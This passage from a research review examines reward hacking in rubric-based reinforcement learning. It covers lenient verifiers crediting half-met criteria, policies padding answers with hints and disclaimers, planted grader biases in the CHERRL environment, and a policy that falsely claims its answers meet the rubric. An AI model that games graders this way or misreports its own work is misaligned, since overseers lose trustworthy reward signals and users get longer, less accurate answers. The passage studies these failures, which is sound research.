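GRPO removes the constant $\rho^+$, which leaves the correct signal multiplied by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. In the rough calculation above, GPT-4o-mini credits 10 of 75 unmet medical criteria and misses 7 of 25 met ones, so the factor is about 0.59. If its errors were random, the policy should have learned more slowly but in the right direction.

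Policies can tolerate a good deal of random error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of maths questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a standard test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, however, a checker for arithmetic wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Training reinforced the use of that word, and the policy got 0.6% of problems right, against 85.6% with a correct checker.

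GPT-4o-mini's errors seem to fall between these cases. The policy didn't come to rely on a single trick, but the new credits it received became steadily less deserved, which random errors alone wouldn't explain.

The main contrary evidence comes from Plesner and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 models against a dozen verifiers on expert-written medical, legal and financial rubrics. A verifier's agreement with frontier models did not reliably predict how well the policy trained against it performed. On the harder HealthBench questions, the 8B policies trained against Gemma 4 26B and Gemma 4 31B both scored 0.34, although the larger Gemma agreed better with the frontier models. The policy trained against Grok 4.20, a more expensive verifier, scored 0.32, and the untrained model scored 0.16.

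Very weak verifiers harmed training. LFM2 24B agreed with the frontier models least of the twelve verifiers, and when it was used to train the smallest policy, the average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one. Training could also fail with a verifier that had moderate agreement. Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier models about as well as Gemma 4 26B did, yet the 8B policy trained against Qwen3 8B scored only 0.08, which Plesner and colleagues could not explain.

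The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues stopped after about 100 steps on HealthBench and 50 on the other tasks, and did not test for reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs with weak and strong verifiers were only 0.012 apart on HealthBench at step 100, but 0.039 apart at step 450. Steps in the two studies aren't strictly comparable because the training settings differ, but a cheap verifier may well be good enough for a short run and become a problem in a long one. Many of the cheap verifiers in the later study were also probably better graders than GPT-4o-mini.

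### Three kinds of marking error

To find out how the verifiers went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training verifier credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the graders' explanations and wrote one sentence on what the verifier had failed to enforce. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into three groups. The examples here are invented.

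In 36.0% of cases, the verifier gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. For example, an answer might tell a patient to stop taking ibuprofen but leave out the kidney test that the criterion also requires. This group also includes answers that give two examples when the criterion asks for three.

In 34.6%, the verifier treated implied content as if the answer had stated it. For example, a criterion might require the answer to say that frequent use of painkillers can itself cause headaches. The verifier could mark this criterion as met when the answer advises the patient to cut down on painkillers but never says why.

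In the remaining 29.4%, the verifier gave credit for discussing a related topic without making the exact claim. For example, a criterion might require the answer to say that a headache with fever and a stiff neck needs emergency care. The answer instead has a paragraph on how flu causes fever and headaches, and the verifier credits it because the subject matches.

All three errors make marks easier to earn. An answer can mention half of a requirement, hint at a claim or touch on a subject without getting the medicine right, and a long answer can do this for many criteria at once. In medical training, average answer length grew 4.1-fold with the weak verifier and 2.8-fold with the strong one. In science training, it grew 2.4-fold with the weak verifier and 1.6-fold with the strong one.

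The first kind of error broke a rule in the grading instructions, which required the verifier, GPT-4o-mini, to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet, except where the criterion merely listed examples. Writing one requirement per criterion might prevent many of these errors. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) told the experts who wrote criteria for *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, to write them this way. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether doing so reduces exploitation.

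The proportions of the three kinds of mistake hardly changed during training or between the weak and strong verifiers. But the strong verifier made many fewer mistakes overall, which suggests that better models can reduce all three kinds. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking the stable proportions as a sign of fundamental limits to rubric verification. The proportions also depend on how the models sorted the mistakes. GPT-5.4 was told to explain why the verifier "was fooled" in terms of a structural requirement, and wasn't asked to consider whether the panel had been too strict.

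A verifier can be too strict about points that an answer implies but doesn't state. If an answer says a patient should cut down on painkillers, a doctor might reasonably accept that it has made the point about painkillers causing headaches.

### Checking the panel against experts

The exploitation rate is calculated as if the panel of language models is always correct when it is unanimous. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compared the panel's marks with those of medical and science experts on 100 prompts in each field, covering about 3,200 criteria per field.

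They measured agreement by macro-F1. The F1 score for "met" combines the fraction of a grader's "met" marks that the experts share with the fraction of the experts' "met" marks that the grader also gives. Macro-F1 averages that score with the equivalent score for "not met", so a grader can't do well by giving the more common mark every time. The last row below counts a unanimous rejection by the panel as a single grader's "not met".

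| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Panel, unanimous rejection | 80.5 | 80.3 |

A score of about 80 is probably close to how well one expert agrees with another. In PRBench, two experts grading the same answers scored 81.3 against each other, and GPT-4.1 scored 80.2 against the experts. HealthBench criteria seem harder to agree on. Borgohain and Mariathas report a macro-F1 of 70.9 for GPT-4.1 on them, about the same as the physicians' agreement with one another.

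The check against the experts supports using the panel, but it also shows smaller differences between the graders. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts as well as the panel members did. When GPT-OSS-120B and the panel disagree, there is little reason to assume that the panel is right, so some of the 15% to 28% exploitation under the strong verifier may be due to the panel's errors. GPT-4o-mini trailed GPT-OSS-120B by 9 to 16 points in agreement with the panel, but by only 4 to 6 points in agreement with the experts.

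Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as a conservative lower bound on the hacking that humans would find. The unanimity rule makes the rates lower than a majority vote would. But macro-F1 doesn't measure whether the panel is stricter or more lenient than the experts, and an overly strict panel would inflate the rates. In the research-plan study, models often rejected criteria that most of the human experts had accepted.

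Unanimity is also weaker evidence if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how one sentence relates to another, and found that their combined votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. Rubric grading may differ. In Plesner and colleagues' comparison, three newer frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) were unanimous on 81.5% of HealthBench criteria and disagreed on the rest. Two rubric experts also reviewed 50 of Claude's marks on HealthBench and found no errors, though the sample is small.

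The expert check doesn't show whether the grader was accurate on the trained policies' answers, because no expert marked them. The check used different rubrics from those used in training, and its answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, older models that hadn't been trained for hundreds of steps to produce answers a verifier would credit. A grader might agree with experts on ordinary answers and still misjudge answers full of hints and half-met requirements.

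Even so, the panel's excessive strictness probably doesn't explain the rise in exploitation under GPT-4o-mini. If the panel were equally strict throughout, the whole curve would be higher but no steeper. The share of cases where answers implied content that humans would accept also stayed about the same, so greater reliance on implied content doesn't appear to explain the rise. The HealthBench score, which comes from a different grader and different rubrics, fell, which is also consistent with a real rise in exploitation.

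Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once. Their margins of error therefore cover variation from the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs, and Gupta and Joshi list the study among important results with this kind of limited support. The repeats with larger policies strengthen the evidence, since three separate runs against GPT-4o-mini in medicine showed the same climb, but the strong verifier's flat curve comes from only one run in each field.

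### A stopping signal without a panel

Using three frontier models to regrade answers throughout training would defeat the purpose of a cheap verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a different signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy and the rubric.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and ask it to answer a prompt in a way that meets the criteria without mentioning them. They then take the finished answer and calculate how probable the same policy finds it in two situations. In one, the policy still has the rubric. In the other, it has only the prompt, as it does in training. No new answer is needed for this step, because a language model can assign a probability to any text, token by token. The gap is the difference between the two average log-probabilities:

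$$\Delta^{(t)} = \ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}$$

Here $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is the log-probability with the rubric and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is the log-probability without it. Suppose that before training $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is −0.6 and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is −0.9, so the gap $\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}$ is −0.3. If $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ later rises to −0.7 and $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ doesn't change, the gap shrinks to −0.1. The policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it would write if it could see it.

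If the policy is instead learning to collect undeserved credit, its answers shift towards ones that satisfy the verifier but differ from those it writes when it follows the rubric openly. The gap should stop closing and may widen again, even while the training reward rises.

This happened in both weak-verifier runs. The gap came closest to zero in the middle of training, near the peak of the panel's reward, while GPT-4o-mini's reward was highest at the final checkpoint. In the strong-verifier runs, all three measures were best near the end. The correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97 in each of the four runs. Any two curves that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly, so the matching peaks are better evidence than the correlations.

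In the weak-verifier medical runs, the gap and the panel's reward peaked at the same checkpoint for the 7B policy (step 250) and the 14B policy (step 200). For the 32B policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's reward at step 400. Stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training reward's peak. The difference in quality is small, but stopping at the gap's peak also saves the computation for the remaining steps.

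The method would fail if the answers written with the rubric got worse during training, because the gap between them and the ordinary answers could then close without the ordinary answers improving. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel mark the rubric-guided answers from both weak-verifier runs, and the quality of these answers held steady. In medicine they earned between 0.75 and 0.83 of the available reward, while the policy's ordinary answers never exceeded 0.38. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could read the criteria, so it could already meet most of them, and training mainly had to teach it what to include without being told.

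The gap stopped closing and then widened in the weak-verifier runs, where answers grew most. This suggests that longer answers don't explain why the gap closed. If it had closed simply because the policy got used to the stock phrases and headings of long, rubric-style text, it should have closed furthest in those runs.

The self-internalization gap cannot reveal faults in the rubric, because its target is rubric-guided answers. In the strong-verifier medical run, the gap kept closing until near the end of training, yet judges comparing whole answers without the rubric mostly preferred the untrained model's answers.

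## A strong verifier applying an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues compared whole answers to look for harm that accurate marking can't detect. For each of 500 prompts, the three models of the reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) compared the base model's answer with the final answer of the medical policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it didn't.

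The panel found that the trained model's answers met more of the criteria but were worse overall. Grading errors by GPT-OSS-120B can't explain this split, because the panel made both judgments without it.

### What the judges preferred

Without the rubric, the judges rated both answers on five qualities from 1 to 7, then gave each an overall score. They saw every pair in both orders, so a bias towards the first answer would cancel out.

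| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

On a given prompt, the rubric result barely helped predict which answer the judges would prefer without the rubric. Excluding ties, a majority of judges preferred the base model's answer in 82% of cases where the trained model had won on the rubric and in 86% of cases where the base model had won.

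The same decline appeared in all four training runs. With GPT-5.4 as judge, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak verifier and 0.95 under the strong one. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the strong verifier roughly halved the decline. That is about right for medicine but understates the improvement in science, where the decline was four-fifths smaller. Even so, the science policy trained against the strong verifier won only 37.6% of comparisons with its base model.

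These figures suggest that the weak verifier did much more harm than the panel's rubric marks indicated, since those marks still rose overall. The verifier's leniency and the rubric's gaps probably compound each other. GPT-4o-mini gave credit for hints and loosely related remarks, which are easy to add, and the rubric did little to discourage the policy from adding them.

### What the criteria covered

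To explain the split, Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort the 12,956 criteria for these prompts by what the grader had to check. The last two columns below show how much of the available weight each model earned.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
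| Has a suitable style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Is free of errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids particular content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The presence-based criteria account for essentially all of the rise in the total score from 29.2% to 42.7%. Disclaimers alone account for about a fifth of the rise, although they carry only a twelfth of the weight. A policy can meet many of these criteria by ending every answer with advice to see a doctor.

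A rubric writer can usually list the few facts that a good answer needs, but not every way an answer could go wrong. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a criterion worth nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Another adds an irrelevant remark about the solubility of calcium carbonate in acid. Both get full marks, and the writer could have penalised the digression only by foreseeing it. Rezaei and colleagues treat the first addition as an improvement, but it is false, since sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. The rubric therefore misses a factual error as well as a digression.

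Some of these rubrics included a general criterion that the answer contain no incorrect statements. Such a criterion is hard to grade because the grader has to check every claim in the answer. It is also all-or-nothing, so after the first error, further errors don't lower the score, while each additional fact may still raise it.

This explanation does not fit well with the results on factual errors. The trained model did slightly better on the rubric's criteria about errors, but the same three models that graded those criteria gave it a lower rating for factual correctness when they judged without the rubric. They may check facts less carefully when they grade about 26 criteria in a single call than when they are instructed to look for false claims. Those instructions may also have made them too harsh.

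HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5% on absence-based ones. The pattern of change was similar but weaker, with satisfaction of presence-based criteria rising from 40.6% to 49.3% while satisfaction of absence-based criteria barely changed, from 71.2% to 70.9%.

### Longer answers and more false claims

During training, the average answer to the RubricHub prompts grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues counted the factual claims in answers to 200 prompts at eight checkpoints and found that both the total number of claims and the number of false claims rose.

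They then asked whether answers gained false claims as they met more criteria. Pooling the answers from all the prompts gives a misleading result because the prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose that on an easy prompt, training raises the share of criteria met from 60% to 70% and the number of false claims from one to two. On a hard prompt, the share rises from 20% to 30% and the number of false claims from four to five. Training has added a false claim on each prompt, but across all four answers, those that meet more criteria tend to have fewer false claims, with a correlation of −0.84. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox.

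The remedy is to compare each prompt only with itself. If $x_{i,t}$ is the value for prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and $\bar{x}_i$ is that prompt's average over all checkpoints, the analysis uses

$$\tilde{x}_{i,t} = x_{i,t} - \bar{x}_i$$

In the invented example, the correlation becomes +1. In the real data, the correlations were more modest.

| Correlation within prompts | Answer length | Total claims | False claims | Share of claims that are false |
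|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based satisfaction | +0.53 | +0.44 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
| Absence-based satisfaction | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

As answers met more presence-based criteria, they contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false did not rise. The simplest explanation is that the policy made more claims at about the same error rate. This is still bad for patients, who read more false statements and have no easy way to identify them.

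The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Subtracting each prompt's average removes differences in difficulty between prompts but not the trend over training, and any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. Absence-based satisfaction stayed nearly flat, so it was unlikely to correlate much with length. On HealthBench, the correlation between presence-based satisfaction and false claims was only +0.07.

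In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question usually scored higher with all six judges, but this correlation doesn't show that length itself earns marks. One model's answers were 2.3 times as long as another's, yet the two models' average scores were almost identical (0.875 and 0.868). The judges gave marks for the criteria an answer covered, and answers that covered more of a question's criteria also tended to be longer. Prompting for longer answers can still raise scores, as it did for two models on clinical questions in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026).

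The length correction introduced with HealthBench Professional gives a rough idea of what is at stake. As *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes it, an answer of $\ell$ characters with score $s$ receives

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

where $c$ is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for the benchmark's hard subset. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy gained 0.096 on HealthBench while its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The smaller coefficient would remove 0.040 of the gain, and the larger one would remove all of it. Neither coefficient is meant for the full benchmark, but the choice of length penalty can clearly decide whether this policy improved.

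### How the instructions shaped the verdict

The rubric-free judges still had a standard, since they were prompted to pay special attention to factual correctness and count specific false claims. They were also instructed to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer.

The rating scale for factual correctness also used counts. One or two false claims meant a 5, three or four meant a 3, and five or more meant a 1. An answer with one false claim in 20 would therefore get a 5, while a longer but equally reliable answer with three false claims in 60 would get a 3. Padding could also lower the ratings for relevance and conciseness. Rating answers this way is defensible for medical advice, but it favours the shorter base answers.

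Changing such instructions can reverse a judge's verdict. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained the same base model on RubricHub with several rewards. One resulting policy wrote answers nearly three times as long as the base model's. It won 20.7% of medical comparisons under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and 88.6% under a prompt from Rezaei and colleagues that asks judges to consider depth and level of detail and to ignore length. Ryu and colleagues didn't retest the policy trained on the ordinary rubric reward, so it is unclear whether the verdict on it would also have changed.

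Judges without a rubric don't always prefer the base model. When Rezaei and colleagues trained the same base model on human-written rubrics for general questions, its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 30.0% to 46.4%. But training barely changed the win rate with AlpacaEval's statistical correction for length, which went from 28.2% to 28.0%.

Model judges usually favor longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the judges' ranking of answers to real medical questions. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges went against this tendency, either because of their instructions or because the trained model's answers were bad enough to outweigh the preference for length.

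An example from Ryu and colleagues shows how bad such answers can get. A user asks whether allergies cause coughing and which medicine might help. The policy trained on the ordinary rubric reward gives an answer, closes with good wishes, and then starts again, listing the same three antihistamines four times before the text breaks off. A reader can see the problem without a model judge. However, Ryu and colleagues chose this example, and it comes from a run in which answers grew even longer than in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment.

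One model's quirks don't explain the original result, because all three judges agreed on it. GPT-5.4 preferred the base model on 73.0% of prompts, Gemini on 72.4% and Claude on 68.0%, and all three rated the trained model higher for completeness and lower for correctness, conciseness and relevance. The judges could still share a bias, and because they all received the same instructions, their agreement doesn't show how the instructions affected their judgments.

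The problem also appears with HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, so it is not peculiar to RubricHub's machine-written criteria. The judges again found the trained model's answers more complete (+0.84) but less correct (−0.42), less concise (−1.38) and slightly less relevant (−0.27). The overall decline was only 0.24 points, though, and a majority of judges preferred the base model in just 57% of the comparisons without ties.

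The physicians' criteria were also a better guide to the judges' preferences. When the base model won on the HealthBench rubric, the judges also preferred its answer 74% of the time when they judged without the rubric. When the trained model won, they split almost evenly. Mahmoud and colleagues say that HealthBench shows the same pattern, but only the direction is the same, not the strength. The HealthBench comparison used the same judges and instructions, so it doesn't address either of those concerns.

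No physician compared the answers in either test. The closest human evidence comes from *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026), which used rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model to advise hospital doctors. Its answers were about 8,300 characters long, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5. In blinded comparisons with the base model, two orthopaedic surgeons preferred the trained model 89.5% of the time, and two family doctors preferred it 62.7% of the time. The surgeons valued exhaustive answers because missing something could be negligent. The family doctors wanted the answer first and objected to exhaustive tests when resources were limited.

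This study used a different task, and its rubrics drew on what later happened to each patient and penalized unsafe advice. It therefore can't show that physicians would have overruled Mahmoud and colleagues' judges. It does show that doctors can prefer a rubric-trained model that gives long answers, and that the right amount of detail depends on the reader.

### Testing the proposed cause

Mahmoud and colleagues present the imbalance between the two types of criteria as a plausible mechanism but acknowledge that their analysis is correlational. They didn't retrain a policy with rebalanced rubrics to see whether the decline would disappear.

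Ryu and colleagues did so a few months later. They first reproduced the original problem with a different training verifier, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Training on the ordinary rubric reward raised the share of presence-based criteria the policy met from 20.3% to 35.3%, but lowered the share of absence-based criteria it met from 40.4% to 37.2%. The trained policy won only 3.1% of medical comparisons with the base model. It won 38.6% of science comparisons, which is close to Mahmoud and colleagues' figure.

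The verifier then increased the weights of the absence-based criteria during training. The medical win rate rose only to 8.5%, and on HealthBench it fell from 7.1% to 6.3%. If low weights were the main cause, increasing them should have helped much more. Heavier weights only strengthen the prohibitions that a rubric already contains. A repeated list of antihistamines still receives no penalty if no criterion forbids repetition.

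A reward that also measured the share of sentences that were necessary and correct raised the medical win rate to 68.0%. The answers averaged about 3,500 characters, compared with 9,200 under the ordinary rubric reward and 2,400 for the base model. These results suggest that the rubrics did not check enough of each answer. The comparison is partly circular, because the new reward trained the policy on qualities that the judges' instructions emphasised. However, the same policy won 84.8% of comparisons under Rezaei and colleagues' prompt, which is more favourable to detail, so its advantage over the base model did not depend on instructions that emphasised those qualities.

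## Training against judges with known biases

Mahmoud and colleagues had to infer from regraded answers which of GPT-4o-mini's grading errors their policy had learned to exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead added a known bias to the reward, trained a policy, and recorded the step at which it began to exploit that bias. They call their test environment CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL).

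### A clean score plus a bonus

Two judges mark every answer in CHERRL. One scores the answer against the rubric in the ordinary way, which gives a clean score between 0 and 1. The other checks only whether the answer has a feature that the researchers picked beforehand. The policy's reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. Both judges are the same open model, Qwen3.5-27B, with different instructions.

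A half-point bonus can rank a worse answer above a better one. A health answer with a clean score of 0.4 that ends by wishing the reader a quick recovery gets 0.9, while a better answer with a clean score of 0.8 and no good wishes gets 0.8. GRPO then makes the worse answer more likely. The feature raises the reward as long as including it lowers the clean score by less than 0.5.

Wang and colleagues tested four kinds of planted bias. The lexical bias rewarded particular words or phrases, such as "empower" in the instruction-following run and a "feel free" closing in the health run. The tone bias rewarded blessings and similar warm closings, the format bias rewarded a set three-part structure, and the self-praise bias rewarded statements about the answer's own quality. Self-praise can also appear without a planted bias. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy in ordinary rubric training increasingly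 claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric even when the requested derivation was missing, and the judge could still score them highly.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two sets of prompts, HealthBench and VerInstruct, for a total of eight biased runs. VerInstruct is a collection of instructions with checkable constraints. For comparison, they also trained the model on each set without any bonus.

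### Dating the onset

Onset requires two signals to pass a threshold at the same step. The first is the reward gap, the average difference between the biased reward and the clean score. The two differ only by the bonus, so the gap is half the share of answers that earned it. A gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earned the bonus. The second signal is how often the feature occurs among answers with a reward of at least 0.99, according to a text-matching rule written for each run. Wang and colleagues smoothed both signals over five steps.

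Any single threshold would be arbitrary, so each run is tested with every combination of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four frequency thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). The most common of the twelve candidate dates is used as the onset, and the earliest and latest give a range.

The two signals are less independent than they look. An answer with the bonus counts as high-scoring with a clean score of at least 0.49, while an answer without it needs at least 0.99, so the feature will necessarily be more common among high-scoring answers. Both signals can also appear while the clean score is still rising. The onset therefore marks when the shortcut becomes common, and evidence of harm has to come from the clean score and outside tests.

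In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus, and the biased reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The last column of the table below gives the score on IFBench for the instruction runs and on HealthBench for the health runs.

| Task and rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 27.3 |
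| Instructions, set format | 301 | 301–443 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 23.7 |
| Health, warm closing | 68 | 68–79 | 43.2 |
| Health, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 44.4 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 36.1 |

Most of these onsets are precise, but the format run's candidate onsets span 142 steps, so placing its onset at step 301 is largely a matter of convention.

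To check that people can see the shortcuts too, five of the researchers labelled 120 answers from four of the runs as showing no shortcut, a weak one or a dominant one. They did not know which step each answer came from. For every answer, at least three of the five chose the same label. The researchers report this agreement but not whether their labels change at the computed onset.

### What the hacked policies lost

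Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Clean training raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4, and every hacked policy scored lower than its cleanly trained counterpart. The three hacked instruction policies also scored below the untrained model. On HealthBench, the policies that learned warm closings or stock phrases scored slightly above the untrained model, so they mainly lost the improvement that clean training would have brought. The health policy that learned self-praise scored 6.7 points below the untrained model.

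The IFBench losses are the strongest evidence because programs, rather than a model, check whether an answer follows the instructions. Results from model judges are harder to interpret. The self-praise policy from the instruction runs had the worst IFBench score, yet it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a model compares answers to general prompts. The cleanly trained policy scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that patterns such as self-praise misled the Arena-Hard judge. A two-point difference between single runs could also be chance.

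During training, the clean judge stands in for human judgment. Two of the researchers checked it by marking answers from 24 sampled steps against the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is reasonably close, but an average error doesn't show whether the clean judge also scores answers with the planted feature too highly. Qwen3.5-27B may give self-praising answers slightly higher marks without being instructed to. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which dates hacking by comparing a training judge with a stronger one, points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's curve but can't make two curves diverge. However, a bias towards the planted feature would have a growing effect as the feature spread, raising the clean score as hacking took hold and hiding part of the decline. This mostly doesn't affect the onset dates, since the clean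 score cancels out of the reward gap.

### Why some biases take longer to find

The earliest onset came at step 68 and the latest at step 478. Wang and colleagues call the speed with which a policy finds a bias its discoverability, and they argue that it depends on how often the feature already accompanies good answers. They measure this with an odds ratio. Let $p$ be the share of good answers that have the feature and $q$ the share of the other answers that have it, where a good answer is one with a clean score above 0.5. Then

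$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}$$

A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones.

Suppose a sample from early training has 100 good answers, of which 10 contain self-praise, and 110 poor answers, of which 20 do. The odds of self-praise are 10 to 90 among the good answers and 20 to 90 among the poor ones, so the odds ratio is 0.5. Wang and colleagues found similar odds ratios over the first 60 steps of training, 0.53 for instructions and 0.57 for health.

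The other ratios were higher, at 0.86 for the format and 1.09 for particular words in the instruction runs, and 0.91 for particular words and 1.02 for warm closings in the health runs. Within each task, a higher ratio always went with an earlier onset. A plausible explanation is that the clean score reinforces a feature alongside the bonus when the feature comes with good answers, and works against the bonus when it comes with poor ones.

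However, six onsets are weak evidence for a correlation. If ratio and onset were unrelated, the order of the onsets would still be the exact reverse of the order of the ratios in both tasks about one time in 36. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because self-praise has the lowest ratio and the latest onset in both tasks, so the two results are not fully independent. The ratios are also imprecise. The format run's ratio is 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. Onset also depends on the size of the bonus. In the health run with particular words, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70, while the odds ratio stayed between 0.79 and 0.91.

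Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and onsets can vary substantially between repeats. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks, and defined onset as the step where half of the sampled answers cheat. When they used five runs of a training recipe to predict the median onset of five more runs of the same recipe, the prediction was off by 24% on average. Variation of this size could easily reorder onsets at steps 68, 91 and 116, so their order is uncertain. The gap between these onsets and that of self-praise, at step 460, is probably too large to come from such variation, which suggests that self-praise took much longer to find than stock words or warm closings.

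### How common the feature is at the start

The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is. It would still be 0.5 if half of the good answers and two-thirds of the poor ones contained self-praise, and a policy that produced self-praise that often would receive the bonus from the first training step.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports that a model learned to use a rewarded word sooner when the word was already more common in its output. The one-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for a single word, which differed in each run. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.6% and took 18 steps to reach half, while "copper" started at 0.3% and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was in 47.7% of stories at step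 100, still climbing. Frequency may not fully explain the difference between "copper" and "Tuesday", because "copper" also fits more naturally into a forest story. In coding tasks, Deng and colleagues found that a policy that cheated more often before training could take longer to reach the onset of reward hacking, as they defined it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, looked at frequency and fit together. They ran the arithmetic experiment in which a checker accepted any answer containing "python" and the policy ended up solving almost nothing. They repeated it with many other trigger phrases and measured how well each one went with correct answers:

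$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} A_i^{*}$$

Here $S$ is the set of answers containing the trigger, and $A_i^{*}$ is the advantage answer $i$ would have with a correct checker. A positive $C$ means answers with the trigger are better than average.

Triggers that were common at the start and had a negative $C$ made training collapse. Answers with "python" contained Python-like code followed by an invented output, so rewarding the word reinforced a bad way of doing arithmetic. Common triggers with a positive $C$ caused a plateau instead. With "Certainly", the policy mostly kept its correct reasoning and added the word at the start. Gupta and Joshi report that it reached 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Rare triggers spread if they accompanied correct answers and died out otherwise.

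These results fit the damage in CHERRL quite well. Self-praise was associated with poor answers and caused the largest losses in both tasks, although the policy found it last. The results also suggest that the odds ratio may be a better predictor of how much harm a bias will do than of when the policy will find it.

In the two runs without hacking, the bonus went to warm closings in instruction following and to the set format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare for the policy to find in the time available, and that it might have exploited them with much longer training. The slow rise of "Tuesday" supports this explanation. Egashira and colleagues' results also leave open the possibility that a rare feature disappears for good if it tends to appear in poor answers. Luck may also have played a part. Gupta and Joshi review a study in which ten training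 runs against the same judge differed only in their random seed. Five of them collapsed, so one run without hacking is weak evidence that a bias is harmless.

### Features that are hard to produce

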